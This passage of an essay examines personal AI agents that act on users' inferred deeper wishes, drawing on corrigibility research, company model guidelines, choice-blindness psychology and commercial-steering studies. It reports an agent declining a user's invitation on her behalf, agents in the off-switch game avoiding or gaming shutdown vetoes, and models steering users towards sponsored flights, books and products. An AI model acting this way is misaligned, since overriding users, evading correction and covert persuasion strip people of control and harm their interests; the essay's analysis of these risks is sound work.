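The bluntest remedy is a binding veto, under which the agent stops when Joan says no, whatever it believes. Carey tested this by hard-coding the agent to obey the shutdown instruction, and the value of his game rose from below zero to 0.9. The rule has to be separate from the agent's calculation of what is good for her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward for an agent to maximise can meet all five of a well-known set of conditions for accepting correction in every situation its model covers.

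Carey also found that an agent could avoid the veto. His faulty agent stopped when told to, but took any available path on which nobody could tell it to. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown made it shut down even when it was working properly. Making it indifferent to shutdown worked when avoiding the button left it worse off, but not when avoiding the button brought even a trivial gain. A personal agent can do the equivalent without any ill will. If it answers Joan's friend at midnight, before Joan has seen the invitation, she has no chance to say no. A veto is therefore of little use unless the agent must also show her certain decisions before it acts, which will mean more interruptions for her.

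Joan will also refuse some actions by mistake. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the veto lowers the score by 50 points if the agent's confidence is justified, and most of the refusals the agent obeys are errors. But if the agent is right only 70% of the time, acting on everything would score 400, while deferring would score 600. On these numbers, Joan should want the veto if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that her agent is this overconfident. Relatives were right about patients' wishes 68% of the time, so 70% is not an especially pessimistic guess.

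Some refusals are momentary. If Joan snaps "leave it" when the agent reminds her about her home insurance, it could stop, tell her that the policy lapses on Friday, and ask once more in the morning. It should not keep asking after that, because an agent that learns which prompts a person responds to could easily wear her down. Joan could also ask the agent in advance to hold her to a savings plan and make it hard for her to back out. A later refusal would then conflict with her own earlier instruction, which gives the agent a much better reason to hesitate than a prediction does.

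Another remedy would be to require the agent to accept certain corrections as true, which amounts to setting e to zero for them. This suits questions on which Joan has the last word, such as what she meant by a remark or what she intended to permit. It suits her motives less well, because people can be wrong about their own motives. If the agent had to believe everything she said in a temper, it might conclude that she hates evenings at home. A veto is less restrictive here, since the agent can obey it without changing its opinion.

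The remaining proposal is to keep the agent uncertain. There is a good argument for this with reflective preferences, because behaviour alone cannot settle what someone wants, and nobody can question an ideally informed Joan. An agent that took this into account would hardly ever be 95% sure. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to wait but less helpful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Doubt about Joan's wishes also fails to protect her if the agent doubts her answers too. With e at 0.4, it would consult her only when p was between 40% and 60%.

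The veto is probably the best rule for most of what a personal agent does. A missed evening at home is a small loss, and the rule works even if the agent's model of Joan is badly wrong. It works poorly for someone who cannot judge at all, like the toddler in the car, but the natural solution there is to give the off switch to a parent, so that a human still controls it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

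Both companies have published rules that bear on Joan's dinner. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they must understand people's intentions and values, not merely interpret their instructions. This seems to invite predictions about what people would want on reflection, but the Spec limits how a model may use them. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it may raise such points, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But it should not act as though the user had already made up their mind, however sure it is of where that thinking would lead.

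By that standard, Joan's agent was free to think that she needed a quiet evening and to tell her so, but it should not have declined for her. KIberblick adds that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. So if she had told the agent to accept her friend's invitations, no evidence from her calendar would have justified a refusal.

Her word is not final, however. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The Spec also requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to voice disagreement openly. Mowshowitz welcomes that section but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.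 The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully meet it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should look beyond a person's literal request to her deeper aims and long-term wellbeing, without assuming too much about what she "really" wants. It should respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If it disagrees with how she wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then do it her way. The constitution mentions reflective endorsement mainly when discussing dependence. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection.

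The two documents imply much the same thing about the dinner. Joan would find the Spec easier to cite in a complaint, because one of its sentences describes what her agent did wrong. A model trained to use judgement may better handle cases that no written guidance covers, but it also has more room to reason its way to treating this evening as an exception.

The constitution goes further on the problem of fully updated deference. Under it, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, and this priority should not depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. This avoids the problem in the off-switch game, where the agent defers only while it is unsure. But the oversight is chiefly Anthropic's, along with that of the businesses that build on Claude. For a user's everyday corrections, the constitution relies on Claude's respect for her autonomy, which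 Claude has to weigh against its other concerns.

### Designing for disputes

None of these rules gives Joan a procedure for contesting the refusal. Under the Spec, a model should answer questions about how it used context fully and accurately, so she could at least learn the grounds for the refusal. But the explanation would come from the same model that made the decision, and she would have no one to turn to if she found it unconvincing.

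Researchers on contestable AI have worked on this problem, mostly for systems that public bodies and large companies use to make decisions about people. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews this literature and identifies five features a system should have: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over its decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or third parties scrutinise it. The paper also recommends practices for developers, such as involving people who disagree with one another early in development and continuing to check quality after release.

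Some of this transfers easily to a personal agent. Joan needs a log of what the agent did in her name, with the entries and inferences behind each action, and a button for disputing any of them that also pauses similar actions until the dispute is over. Human review of every declined dinner is harder to justify. A benefits claimant needs a reviewer because she cannot overrule the official herself, but Joan can overrule her agent about her own evening, and a reviewer at the vendor would know less about her evenings than she does. Review is more useful where she cannot change the outcome herself, as when the vendor instructed the agent to protect her rest, or when the two sides read a permission differently, as Robb and Meta did.

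An appeal also has to be able to change the outcome. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared several ways of appealing against Facebook's automated moderation and found that none made people see the system as fairer or more accountable than having no appeal. The title of their paper quotes a participant's explanation that at the end of the day Facebook does what it wants. If Joan disputes an inference and the agent thanks her and edits the sentence but still declines the next invitation, she will probably conclude that correcting it makes no difference.

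## How well people notice errors in descriptions of themselves

Joan can dispute a description only if she recognises that it is wrong. So far she has always known what her agent got wrong, but psychologists have found that people often accept false accounts of their own choices, as well as character sketches that would fit almost anyone. This tendency limits what her corrections can achieve and gives the agent an argument for ignoring them.

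### Defending choices they never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* adds that they had still not detected 70% of the swaps by the end of the experiment. Some justified their supposed choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly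 on measures such as certainty and emotion.

The effect, known as choice blindness, extends beyond faces. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which researchers used double-ended jars to switch the jam that shoppers had said they preferred. When researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals and defended some of the others.

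*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with text written by AI. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better answer in each pair, a task that companies use to collect training data. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer labeled as their choice and asked why they had picked it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. In a pair about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant rejected an answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate after the swap.

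Some of these people may have noticed and said nothing. Nine of Wu's participants who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. To look for such cases, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped 8 of 30 choices on a computer and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise (*Restoring sight in choice blindness*). After the experiment, they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

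With colour photographs, the 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, or 92% including those they identified later. With faces, 23 other participants objected to 60%, or 72% including later identifications. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they did not object to. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants suspected they had pressed the wrong key.

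People who identify a swap later may not have noticed it at the time, since they might just remember which picture they liked. But the pupil measurements make it hard to believe that everyone who stayed silent missed the swap. For an agent that treats silence as consent, it makes little difference whether people miss an error or notice it and say nothing. The difference matters more for the design of a review page, because a clear invitation to report mistakes could help people who notice them but are reluctant to complain.

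### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then a sketch supposedly based on their answers. They all received the same text, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. This tendency to accept vague, general statements as personal ones is called the Forer or Barnum effect.

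Language models write such statements fluently. In 2024, people were asking ChatGPT to tell them something about themselves that they might not know. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, tried this when his account held only a few memory entries, mostly about his software projects. ChatGPT praised his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity". Once he compared the answer with the entries, he could see that it had added almost nothing but flattery.

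Flattery makes people more likely to accept a description. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people play an investment game and then gave them invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. Half received favourable predictions and half unfavourable ones. People found the favourable predictions significantly more valid, reliable and useful, and also more personalised, although none was based on the person. A person's tendency to think reflectively made no significant difference.

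*Divination by Prompt* (2026) found similar enthusiasm on Chinese social media, where many people who had used the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes called it very accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. This evidence is weaker because sceptics seldom join such discussions and people prefer to share predictions that came true.

Even a profile based on real evidence is hard for its subject to judge. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people had 20 short chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then filled in a standard personality questionnaire. Scores from the chats and the questionnaire agreed only moderately, with correlations from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Yet participants rated both at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Both may have been partly right, but an auditor could not use these ratings to decide which one to trust.

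In the most extreme case, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked people to write about their last three days while an "E-meter" appeared to judge how positive or negative their writing was. The researchers described the meter as an intelligent algorithm, but its readings were random. Participants came to trust it anyway. The researchers studied how this trust developed rather than how common it was, so the experiment is better evidence that people can be fooled this way than of how often they are.

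### Wrong about their own reasons

People can also misdescribe themselves without any prompting. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied when people want an AI to draft an email for them. The researchers had GPT-5 write 16 scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of replying, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handle work email each compared 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair they would rather have help with, making 750 choices in total.

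Afterwards, participants ranked the four features, and urgency ranked highest. But in their choices, how strongly they wanted help had no correlation with urgency and a correlation of 0.60 with effort. The team then tested three simple rules for predicting the choices, each weighting the features differently.

| Basis of the rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
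| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

So a designer who relied on what these users said would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it. People mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave on the spot but in 66% of their later reflections. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember because they are stressful, and that a deadline sounds like a more professional reason for wanting help than avoiding hard work.

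The gaps are small, though. Equal weights correctly predicted about nine more of the 750 choices than the stated weights did, and the paper does not report that difference as significant. It does report a significant advantage for the weights based on choices, but these were derived from the same choices that the rules had to predict, which probably helped them. The stated weights also exaggerate what people said, since people ranked urgency only slightly above effort (average positions of 2.06 and 2.18).

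Each rule used the same weights for everyone, so the table does not show how well a person's own account predicts her choices. When individuals' stated priorities were compared with their actual ones, the two were almost unrelated among people comfortable with AI (a correlation of 0.09) and tended to be reversed among those uncomfortable with it (−0.55).

### Can the agent use this against her?

Suppose Joan tells her agent that late dinners do not tire her and that she moved those meetings for another reason. The agent could reply that people often do not know what drives their choices and invent reasons for them. It could then raise its estimate of how often she is wrong, and under the rule from the off-switch game it would stop deferring to her sooner.

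The agent would have some reason to doubt Joan's account of her own motives. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position. But most of the experiments on choice blindness and the Barnum effect measure how often people accept something false. These results give the agent a reason to doubt Joan when she agrees with it, but to dismiss her objection, it would need evidence of how often people reject something true.

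In a study by Grassi and colleagues, participants asked to pick out swapped photographs found 84% of them and wrongly picked 3% of the others. With faces, they found 43% and wrongly picked 9%. If Joan reviewed 100 memory entries, 20 of them false, and did as well as participants did with the photographs, she would flag about 17 false entries and 2 or 3 true ones. If she did only as well as they did with faces, she would flag about 9 false entries and 7 true ones.

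Even in the worse case, more than half the entries she flagged would be false, compared with one in five of all entries. Her objection would therefore be good evidence that the agent was wrong. Her silence would be much weaker evidence that the agent was right, since about 11 of the 84 entries she left alone would still be false. Remembering a photograph is easier than knowing one's own motives, so the figures for a claim about tiredness could be worse. The agent would have to measure them before relying on them.

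The email study gives the agent even less reason to override Joan. Lai and colleagues could say that people were wrong about their preferences only because they treated people's choices as correct. Joan makes a choice when she tells the agent to accept the dinner. The study might justify doubting her explanation for that choice, but not replacing the choice with what she would supposedly choose after more thought, which the study didn't measure. Lai and colleagues also warn that learning from behaviour without telling users risks manipulating their trust, and recommend showing users the patterns in their choices.

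Joan's poor self-knowledge does not make the agent's knowledge of her any better. Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, telling each one that it had preferred an answer it had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement in 4% to 33% of cases. When the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may be steadier, but an agent that cites research on human error should have to show that it does better on the same question.

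The findings do justify more care with consent. As with the MovieLens profiles, Joan may have left an entry alone without approving it, so the agent should ask her directly about any claim that matters.

### Errors that people catch

People are much better at noticing errors about things they know well. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and noticed about 85% of the swaps. In another, people answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and noticed almost every altered answer. People are also more likely to notice changes to views they hold strongly. In both of Grassi's own experiments, they were more likely to object when they had been confident in their choice.

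It is less clear that raising the stakes helps. When Grassi's team offered some participants a better chance of winning a €50 coupon for correct answers, it made no detectable difference, but both groups were already well motivated. Personal relevance may not always help either, judging by the title of *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, the mistakes that ChatGPT users caught were often concrete. ChatGPT had recorded the wrong name for one person and treated another's single request as a habit. Joan would probably notice if her agent recorded the wrong time for a meeting or claimed that she disliked a close friend. But she might well accept "values calm and balance", because it is pleasant and hard to disprove.

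### Making errors easier to see

One remedy is to show the evidence behind each claim. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), a language model scored 20 employees on a communication-style questionnaire, using 90 days of their work messages and meeting transcripts. The employees filled in the same questionnaire, then compared their scores with the model's, alongside its reasons and excerpts from their conversations.

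In 411 reviews of individual traits, people agreed with the model 141 times, rejected its score 142 times, settled on a compromise 42 times and adopted the model's score 31 times. The other 55 reviews were unclear. The excerpts let people explain the model's errors. It had mistaken a sarcastic remark for sentimentality and a project manager's professional talk of risk for personal anxiety. It had also attributed other people's comments to the host of a meeting.

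This is a much more critical response than the E-meter received, but the study had no comparison group without excerpts, and nobody independently established who was right in each dispute. Evidence can also mislead. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) found that making a working emotion detector more transparent raised some people's opinion of its accuracy and lowered others'.

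People may also look harder for mistakes when asked to. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues invited people to reflect critically on emotion-reading AI for about a week, and the participants described factors that made it inaccurate. A review page could ask Joan "What is wrong or missing here?" instead of offering only an approve button.

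Software could remove some weak claims before Joan sees them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a language model to classify each claim about a user as grounded in the evidence, reasonably inferred, based on a stereotype or fabricated. It separately checks whether the claim is true. This would help with flattering inventions, which Joan might accept because they sound right.

The Barnum effect would be easier to detect if people compared descriptions of themselves with alternatives. The agent could show Joan its summary of her alongside summaries of two other users, all equally flattering and stripped of identifying details, and ask which one was hers. If she could not tell, the summary would contain little that was specific to her. To test a single claim, the agent could show her "late dinners tire her" and "she moves meetings for unrelated reasons", along with the evidence for each,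 but not reveal which one was in its model.

Predicted actions are easier to judge than traits. Shang and colleagues also gave each participant ten workplace situations with three possible replies, without saying how the model had produced them. Participants ranked the reply based on the model's profile and excerpts first in 42.5% of cases, a generic reply in 32.5%, and a reply based on their own questionnaire answers in 25%. The excerpts may explain much of that advantage, so the result does not show that the model understood people better than they understood themselves. But participants could reject a reply that sounded wrong without being able to say which trait was mistaken. Joan, for example, can tell the agent straight away whether it should turn down her friend on Thursday, even if she is unsure whether she "needs more rest".

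An auditor could also measure how carefully Joan reviews. With her consent, the software could add five false entries to a list of fifty, withhold them from the agent, and reveal them when she finished. If she caught all five, her approval of the rest would be some evidence that they are accurate. If she caught only one, the agent should keep treating the entries she approved as guesses.

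## How a vendor's interests can pass as the user's deeper wishes

A false description of Joan is more worrying if somebody profits when she fails to notice it. Isaiah Berlin described a political version of this danger in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. In his account, rulers divide a person into an everyday self, with its foolish wishes, and a "real" self that wants whatever is rational or good. They can then ignore what people say they want, and even bully them, in the name of their real selves.

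Berlin allowed that forcing someone to do something may occasionally be good for her. He objected to the further claim that nobody is forcing her, because deep down she has chosen it herself. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what she would choose if she were a different person as what she chooses now. Joan's agent did something similar on a small scale when it declined the dinner in her name, so that her friend received the agent's judgement as if it were Joan's.

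Suppose Joan asks her agent for a hotel near the station for under $150. It books one on a quiet street for $190 and explains that she would put sleep before savings if she thought about it. The hotel pays the agent's vendor a commission. The explanation may still be true, but it is hard to see how Joan could refute it. If she complains about the price, the vendor can reply that she always underestimates how tired she gets. If she sleeps badly, one bad night shows little about what she would want in general. A single choice can't easily refute any claim about what someone would want on reflection, but here the vendor also earns money from the claim.

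Commercial steering is a shift in recommendations towards what pays the vendor, compared with what the agent would recommend without that incentive. It can happen without anyone lying or intending it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the central problem as distinguishing help that benefits the user from influence that serves a conflicting interest. The paper points out that when payment affects how a model composes its answer, there may be no separate advertisement to label.

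Berlin worried about governments, which can imprison people. A vendor can't, and Joan can switch to another agent. But people usually know when a government is forcing them to do something, while Joan may never learn that there was a cheaper hotel.

### What Muse earns and what it is told

Meta says that Muse carries no advertising, but Meta plans to charge merchants fees. These fees would give Meta an interest in users buying something rather than nothing. If some merchants paid more than others, Meta would also have an interest in where users bought it. Users could not detect either interest by looking for adverts.

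The reported instructions for how Muse should shop come from Profound, which sells related software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They also include an instruction to save the shopper money. This counts in Meta's favour, because an agent that looks for lower prices will reduce any fee that rises with the price. But the instruction applies only once there is something to buy. Muse is designed to infer goals that users have not stated, so it might conclude from Joan's messages that she wants to sleep better, and suggest a mattress. It could then find her an excellent price when she really needed to stop taking work calls at eleven at night. There is no evidence that Muse does this. The example only shows that an agent can save a shopper money on every purchase and still serve a vendor that profits from purchases.

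Other companies have chosen advertising. Maier, Sopa and colleagues note in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) that OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. An advert beside an answer need not affect the answer. Cases where payment does affect the advice are harder, and payment can have this effect well before the agent recommends anything.

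### Which options the agent looks at

Shoppers used to get search results, endorsements and shop rankings from different places, and could decide how far to trust each. ProMarket argues that this separation is eroding as conversational assistants combine search with advice. If Joan's agent shows her three hotels, she cannot tell whether it looked at any others, or which ones.

Most research on this step concerns the shop's interests rather than those of the agent's vendor, but it shows how much a ranking can influence an agent's choice without any false statement. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in a simulated shop designed to promote certain products. The shop lists them first by default, gives them discount badges and displays their reviews more prominently. The reviews are genuine, and the low-stock warnings match the catalogue. The agent can re-sort the list, but it may accept the shop's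 order instead of checking the products against the user's request.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied which listings AI agents inspect when they shop for someone. The agents searched more widely than people do, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected less than it does with human shoppers. Listings in the middle fared worst. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they were set to reason less, and more reasoning reduced the disadvantage of middle listings in every model that showed it. Reasoning costs the vendor money, so a vendor that chose a lower setting to save money could leave Joan more exposed to the shop's ranking without meaning to favour anyone.

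Agents also respond to labels. Columbia Business School describes experiments in which shopping agents chose products marked "Sponsored" less often and those marked "Overall Pick" more often. This helps shoppers somewhat, but an agent can only discount an incentive it can see, and its own vendor may not label the options that pay the vendor.

### Which question the agent asks

Joan's answers can help her only if the agent asks about things that matter to her. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) analyse a market in which advertisers bid to decide which question an assistant asks. In one example, the assistant can ask either a question that reveals exactly which of several needs the user has or one that reveals nothing. They show that there is no limit to how much better the best question can be than the one the auction picks. Two common alternative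 payment rules don't fix this.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows how a question can steer a shopper's choice even when everyone involved is honest. Two shoppers, who weight the attributes differently, are each choosing between two pairs of headphones, A and B, both within budget. Each pair has three scores out of ten. Two of the scores appear to be for comfort and battery life, since no other reading fits the answers and the choice described below. Li doesn't name the third attribute, so sound quality stands in for it here.

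| | Headphones A | Headphones B | Weight for shopper 1 | Weight for shopper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality | 9 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Price | 103 | 114 | | |

The value of a pair to a shopper is the weighted average of its scores, divided by ten, minus a small penalty for the higher price:

value = Σ (weight × score / 10) − (price − lowest price) / 400

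For shopper 1, who cares most about sound, A is worth 0.612 + 0.088 + 0.060 = 0.760. B is worth 0.272 + 0.220 + 0.060, minus 0.0275 for its price, or about 0.525. For shopper 2, who cares most about comfort, A is worth 0.530 and B is worth 0.801. So shopper 1 should buy A and shopper 2 should buy B.

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both shoppers truthfully answer comfort. Battery life is irrelevant to the choice because the two pairs score the same on it, and the question omits the one attribute on which A is better. A separate recommender, which has no information about any sponsor, then picks B for both shoppers.

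The recommender reasons correctly. If it treats all possible weights as equally likely at first, its best guess for each attribute's weight is a third. Learning that comfort matters more than battery life raises its guess for comfort to a half, lowers battery life to a sixth and leaves sound at a third. On those guesses, B is worth about 0.71 and A 0.60. Anyone who read the conversation would see a sensible question, a truthful answer and a recommendation that followed from it, but could not tell that shopper 1 had bought the wrong headphones. If the assistant had asked about sound and comfort instead, the answers would have distinguished the two shoppers.

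Li then tested how much difference the question makes. In 40 cases involving chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the question under one of three instructions. The first was to ask a useful question about a real trade-off. The second added that the platform benefited from selling a particular product, but that the model should remain helpful. The third was to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's.

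With the neutral instruction, simulated shoppers ended up with the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The mild incentive did not change this rate, and the model still asked about both attributes that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases. The targeted questions raised the rate to 70%, leaving the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The results were almost the same whether a language model or a fixed statistical rule made the recommendation, so the problem was the information rather than how the recommender used it.

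A model that checked 20 of the targeted conversations rated every recommendation as consistent with the shopper's answers, although five shoppers had done noticeably worse than they could have. When prompted separately, the same model flagged all 20 questions as failing to cover the real trade-off. A reviewer who checks only whether a recommendation fits what the user said would therefore miss this kind of steering.

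The experiment is small and artificial. Li invented the shoppers and their weights, all the product categories follow one template, and the only harmful questions came from a model instructed to write them. The experiment shows that steering by question is possible but gives no evidence that any vendor does it. The agent's questions to Joan deserve the same scrutiny. If it asked, "Would you rather rest on Thursday or catch up on work?", she would answer truthfully, but the question leaves out her friend.

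### How it reads an ambiguous answer

People rarely state their priorities as precisely as Li's shoppers could have. If Joan says she wants "somewhere decent", the agent has to decide how much she would pay for it, probably by guessing what sort of person she is.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, one of which cost nearly twice as much but came from an airline that paid the booking company. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid it but did not require them to. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

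The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, since the same price difference matters less to a rich person. But the flights had comparable schedules, so the rich user got nothing for the extra money. The models seem to have treated her ability to afford the flight as a reason to buy it, a step that can easily be missed when the recommendation is presented as a claim about her deeper wishes.

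Maier and colleagues repeated this experiment on ten newer open models and two of the original ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. In a further test on GPT-3.5, the team varied the user's wealth and the size of the commission. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% never changed it by more than 7. The model recommended the sponsored option unless the user seemed too poor, and was evidently not calculating the company's profit.

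These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Of the same replies from the open models, one AI judge classed 47% as sponsored recommendations and another classed 71%. All the models in the study by Wu and colleagues are also now out of date. The differences between conditions are more reliable than the exact rates.

Whom the model is told it works for may matter too. According to Li, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, another 2026 paper, by Wadi and Ma, varied which party a shopping agent belonged to. According to its subtitle, the assigned role induces sponsorship bias. A personal agent would have an advantage here if its instructions said that it works for Joan. However, when Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. So until somebody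 has tested an agent, an instruction to put the shopper first or save her money is weak evidence of what it does.

### What happens when nobody decides

Defaults can steer a user who has been asked nothing and has given no instructions. Joan's agent might renew a subscription unless she objects, or order from the shop it used last time. Whoever sets these defaults makes many small decisions that she will never review, and can always say that she would have wanted the convenience.

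An agent can also reopen a decision the user has already made. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The models made no false statements about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

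A good assistant would sometimes mention an alternative, and Joan would be glad to hear of a cheaper flight, but the alternative in this experiment was substantially more expensive. One sign of commercial steering is that the agent revisits a user's decision mainly when doing so would make the vendor money.

Users can close some of these gaps by stating a rule. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. The team credits the table, but the request also included a rule for choosing. A different request, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight but no table, lowered the rate to 2.4%. Both requests probably worked because they left the model little to infer.

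This helps much less with a personal agent. Joan can ask for the cheapest flight, but she has no similar measure for choosing how to spend Thursday evening, and she can't attach a rule to a suggestion she didn't know was coming. The people most at risk may also be the least able to protect themselves. In one test, the user described financial distress to a model that had been instructed to promote sponsors, including payday lenders. The ten open models mentioned these lenders or payday loans in about 96% of replies, though this keyword count included occasional warnings.

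### Steering real readers

The experiments described so far involved simulated users. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two with real people. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored.

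Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In one group, the chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally. In the other three, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label, another had a chatbot that was told to hide what it was doing, and the third had neither.

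Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. They also chose whether to keep their book or take $1. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books | Fall in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
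| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about 5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about 5 points |

Persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 22.4% to 61.2%. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, and the warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias, although those who did usually identified the right books.

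The chatbots mostly promoted sponsored books by making the alternatives less appealing. They added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. The only promotional technique with a significant link to success was personalisation, which meant presenting a book as suited to that particular reader. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no more likely than the others to suit the reader. Yet the models personalised their descriptions of sponsored books 65 percentage points more often. This is the closest anyone has come to observing commercial interests presented as a user's own wishes.

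Salvi and colleagues found no clear sign that the chatbots' steering left people worse off. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of participants in each group kept their book instead of taking the dollar, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers had expected the chatbot groups to keep more books. They take the result to mean that the models had genuinely convinced people, because people who had only given in would have taken the money.

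A vendor could fairly cite this as evidence that persuasion did no harm. The books were all decent, and steering a reader from one good novel to another may do her very little harm. But about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most people in every group did not value their choice highly. The test would miss a moderate loss among people who had already decided to take the money. It also cannot distinguish a reader who found a book she liked from one the chatbot talked into liking a book. If people form preferences during the conversation, as Saracay and colleagues argue, a persuasive agent can help create the wish that it later claims to have discovered.

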